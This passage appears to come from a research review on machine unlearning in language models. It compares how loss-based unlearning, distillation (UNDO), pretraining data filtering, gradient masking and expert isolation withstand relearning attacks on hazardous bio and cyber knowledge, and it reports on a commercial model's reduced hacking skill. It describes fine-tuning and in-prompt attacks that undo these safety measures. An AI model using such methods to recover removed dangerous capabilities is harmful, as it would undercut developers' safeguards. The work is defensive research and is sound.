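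The method is less impressive on hazardous knowledge. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on the retain set didn't restore that accuracy. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU from 47.9% to 55.2%. But 42.9% is far above guessing, and the method lowered accuracy on MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%. The attacker also had only retain texts, the case where the theory predicts the best protection.

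### Why damage seems to last in one test and not another

Margin Calibration more than halves the model's usefulness, and its effects largely remain after relearning on 20 samples. By contrast, Sondej and Yang found that most of the forgetting achieved after general loss had risen by 0.1% was reversible. These results conflict only if the tests measure the same thing, which is doubtful for several reasons.

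Sondej and Yang's attacker trains for 100 epochs on four fifths of the facts, while the standard attack in the 14-method test takes 20 steps on 20 questions, which may be too little to repair a badly damaged model. RMU's sudden recovery between 50 and 100 questions looks like a repair that needed more data. Damage also affects the scores differently. A model that writes question marks gets a ROUGE-L of zero whatever knowledge it retains, but it may still choose the right option in a multiple-choice test. In Yin and colleagues' results, a model ruined by plain gradient ascent scored only 0.04 after the attack, better than the average for Margin Calibration, even though its general usefulness was zero.

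Damage may not be the whole explanation, because the larger models kept more of their general knowledge. At 8 billion parameters, Margin Calibration left MMLU accuracy within 0.03 of its earlier level for 11 of the 14 methods, while average ROUGE-L after the attack fell from 0.38 to 0.10 over the 13 methods tested. But MMLU only requires a model to choose an option, so it can miss damage to the model's writing. Singh and colleagues found that a model treated with gradient difference scored 57.5% on MMLU, compared with 59.6% for the original, even though its written answers had become much worse.

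Yin and colleagues also tried an attack that raised the margin directly, and it recovered no more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Where the attack made a held-out answer's margin positive, ROUGE-L averaged 0.20, compared with 0.12 for the other answers. The margin tracks recovery to some extent, but it would under any explanation, because a model that recalls an answer must give its tokens a high probability.

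*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* provides the best model for an experiment to settle this question. It attacks the checkpoint from each epoch of unlearning separately and compares checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten facts and a similar rise in general loss. The paper uses this method to test a change to an activation loss, but the method would work equally well for testing the margin.

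The experiment could start from a model that has unlearned historical dates with NPO. The researchers would continue training one copy with NPO alone and another with the margin term added, using a fixed target because no reference model exists. They would repeat both runs with CIR's filter on two more copies. They would train a fifth copy on unrelated text until its general loss had risen as much as in the other runs, to show the effect of general damage alone. The attacker would then retrain each model on some of the dates until accuracy on the rest stopped rising, and the researchers would score written and multiple-choice answers.

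If the margin term still lowered recovery at equal damage after the longest attack and in both question formats, Yin and colleagues would be right that a fading push is itself a weakness. If its advantage disappeared as the attack went on, the term would only have delayed relearning. If the fifth copy resisted short attacks just as well, damage would be the better explanation for the TOFU results. The filtered copies would show whether the margin matters once training changes only the weights specific to the facts. Given the evidence from CIR and the pruning experiment, the filter will probably make the larger difference for facts learned in pretraining, with a smaller gain from the loss.

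## The case for distillation or data filtering instead

Margin Calibration, CIR and TAR all start from a finished model that contains the hazardous knowledge and change its weights comparatively little. Some researchers doubt that any loss applied to such a model with little compute can reliably remove knowledge. They think a developer must either rebuild the weights after unlearning or never train the model on the knowledge. The high recovery rates after ordinary unlearning support this view, although CIR, which takes less compute than either option, has kept short lists of facts suppressed under heavy retraining.

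### A perfect target is not enough

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what would happen if a loss on the model's outputs succeeded completely. They trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the reference model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages, minimising KL(oracle‖model), the KL divergence weighted by the oracle's probabilities.

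The divergence fell to nearly zero, so the reference model behaved almost exactly like the oracle, which had never seen Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the reference model learned it much faster than the oracle did. They also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The results were similar when the task was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

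The two copies had the same target and loss, so the difference in relearning must come from their starting weights. The oracle also provides the baseline that most relearning tests lack.

This result counts somewhat against the theory that a small answer margin causes relearning. A model that matches the oracle's outputs should have roughly the oracle's margins, but it still relearned quickly. The experiment doesn't refute the theory, because the match may be poor for very unlikely tokens, which barely affect this divergence. It does suggest that reaching a reference model's margins would not be enough to prevent quick relearning.

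### Copying the unlearned model into new weights

Developers rarely have an oracle for hazardous knowledge, but an unlearned model can take its place. Lee and colleagues first suppress the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method. They then use distillation, training a student model from random weights to copy the output probabilities of the unlearned model, its teacher. If the teacher still stores "1948" in its early layers but its outputs no longer show it, nothing in the training pushes the student towards that year.

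They tried this with gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU. They attacked each model for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and used the result from whichever rate worked best for the attacker. With all three methods, the distilled students relearned much more slowly than their teachers. In some cases, the students' relearning curves nearly matched that of a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

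Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages a copy of the unlearned model and uses distillation to repair it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random draw of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.212. Setting both to 1 makes the starting weights completely random. Distillation continues until the student regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or completes one pass through the pretraining data.

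To compare settings, they measured performance on the forgotten material after relearning and calculated

robustness = (UNDO − unlearning only) / (data filtering − unlearning only)

A score of 0 means no improvement over ordinary unlearning, and 1 means the student resists relearning as well as a model trained on filtered data. Raising α increased both robustness and the training needed to repair the student. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with α, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the gain was not meaningful until α reached about 0.55. The noise scale β mattered much less, so most of the benefit seems to come from shrinking the old weights.

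At its strongest, UNDO matched data filtering with 60–80% of the compute. However, the researchers measured compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher at every distillation step. If that adds a third to the compute per step, as is typical for a teacher of the same size, the true figure is about 80–107%. The reduction in labeling is more convincing, because UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

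The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a model they had not pretrained, and repaired it with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number used to pretrain it. The table shows how much general knowledge the model recovered.

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

They had used α = 0.6 in their main comparison on Korean and arithmetic, but here it reduced the model to chance-level accuracy. They settled on 0.25, which made both maximum entropy and RMU more resistant to relearning on WMDP. But after adjusting for the loss of general knowledge, they found that UNDO did about as well as the other methods, including SAM. They attribute this to the small amount of repair data, which is plausible, since α = 0.6 had needed about 35% of the pretraining data for the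 Korean task and 20% for arithmetic. A company with its own pretraining data could check this. Many companies already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, and unlearning before distillation would add little to their costs.

### What the teacher passes on

The choice of unlearning loss still matters, because the student copies the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, maximum entropy produced a teacher that scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8% on the same tasks. The RMU student resisted relearning less well than the other students, though still much better than its teacher.

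Distillation also passes on any harmful knowledge that remains in the teacher's outputs. A teacher that has only learned to prefer refusals may still assign high probability to the original answer once given its opening words, and a student distilled on text containing that answer would learn to do the same. Similarly, a teacher that no longer outputs a fact in English but still does in Spanish would pass it on through any Spanish text in the distillation data. Developers can't easily exclude such text because they would have to label it, and the method's appeal is that it avoids labeling.

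Pushing the answer's probability too far down could also pass the answer on, because the student would copy the unusually low probability of "1948". Maximum entropy should largely avoid both problems. In the language experiment, it raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the 12.5 expected if all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary were equally likely. Gradient difference raised the loss to 35, which means the teacher gave the correct tokens far less probability than a uniform guess would. The gradient difference student still resisted relearning, so any such leak was probably small here.

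The choice of forget set also affects the teacher. Lee and colleagues had trouble unlearning with WMDP's own texts, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. They suspect that the forget and retain texts differ in so many irrelevant ways that the model can satisfy the loss just by learning to tell the two collections apart. They used another language model to convert both collections into questions and answers in the same format, and used those for unlearning instead.

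### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

A developer who has not yet trained the model can remove the hazardous text beforehand. *Deep Ignorance* tests this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list, which a language model compiled from WMDP's biosecurity texts.
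2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those that it judges to contain hazardous biology.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of those in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Another version used the classifier only in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. The full two-stage filter took less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model, and the researchers found no harm to unrelated abilities. The added compute is small only for a developer who was already going to pretrain a model.

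The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The paper reports that this is more than ten times what earlier post-training defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge for harmless training to release.

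The longer attack used text that contained the relevant knowledge, so it instead measures how much training it takes to teach the subject to a model that never learned it. The paper says 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. It argues that good data would be harder to obtain than the compute, since WMDP's texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce and truly hazardous data would take rarer expertise. The models were also weak by current standards. Even the unfiltered one correctly answered only about half of WMDP's biosecurity questions, and a more capable model might infer more from what the filter leaves in.

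Filtering fails when the user supplies the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well but models with circuit breakers did not, so the two defences complement each other. However, no model, including those with both defences, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. The paper notes that a person with a search tool could read the same material without the model. This is reassuring about simple facts, but less so about material that a novice would need help to interpret.

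The researchers also tested whether adding false biology documents to the final stage of training would improve on filtering alone. The documents made the models slightly slower to learn the real material when attacked, but often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents drew the models' attention to biology and helped them exploit clues in the test. Methods that train towards wrong answers could have the same problem, since even false text about a subject can make a model better at questions about it.

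### Confining the knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer must therefore give up a lot of useful text or let some dangerous text through.

Their alternative is to train on the hazardous text but control where the model stores the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea, masking gradients so that chosen data update only chosen parts of a network. The newer version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the hazardous subject.

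| Training text | Weights the model uses | Weights that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | All except reserved | All except reserved |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Harmless text has already taught the rest of the model to work without them.

Masking has an advantage over filtering when some hazardous documents are unlabelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the subject, those documents also update mainly the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, where Spanish was the material to remove. When they left some of the Spanish unlabelled, filtering quickly lost its effect, while masking remained more effective. However, the masked model predicted English less well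 than the filtered one. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as they increased the model's size from 8 to 64 million parameters.

They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. At the same performance on other subjects, masking removed more biology than filtering did, but it needed about 6% more compute. They then measured how much biology text each model had to train on before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

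| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking was therefore as hard to reverse as the stricter filter. This is good evidence that deleting the reserved weights removes most of what the model learned about the subject, though only for very small models and a broad subject. As with filtering, the developer has to choose the subject before pretraining. An advantage is that the same training run can produce both a public model without the reserved weights and a complete one for vetted researchers.

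*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to a model that has already learned the material. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Training on hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts. Training on general text updates only the original experts, and the router can't send that text to the removable ones. The paper argues that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts will then decay because training no longer reinforces it.

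This method would avoid repeating pretraining. However, training does not change the attention blocks, the embeddings or any experts that every token passes through, so whatever they contain about the subject will remain. Knowledge that decays because training no longer uses it may also be easy to recover. The method therefore needs the same relearning tests as any unlearning loss.

### When general skill fills the gap

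Recent evidence from a large commercial model is less encouraging. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of a model whose weights it planned to publish. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

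*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from both the training texts and the reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model is rewarded for success, but kept general coding in both. The company's stated aim was to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a much weaker goal than making the model unable to hack.

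The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about 83% of the uncut version's improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points). The model evidently learned a great deal about exploiting software from general training, unless the filter missed a lot of relevant material.

This doesn't show that general skill can rebuild a capability from nothing. In its announcement on the Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining. It therefore started with everything K3 had learned, including whatever enabled K3 to solve a third of the tasks. General coding practice may have taught it to make better use of security knowledge it already had. To separate the two explanations, Moonshot would have to remove the security material from K3's pretraining data, pretrain the model again, and repeat the later training.

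The test also depends more on skill than on stored facts. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model receives the program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. The prompt therefore contains much of the necessary information, and filtering also failed in biology when the information was in the prompt.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking seems to fall between the two. Some of it depends on facts about known flaws, which a developer could filter out. The rest depends on reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked, and a developer can hardly remove that skill without making the model worse at ordinary programming.
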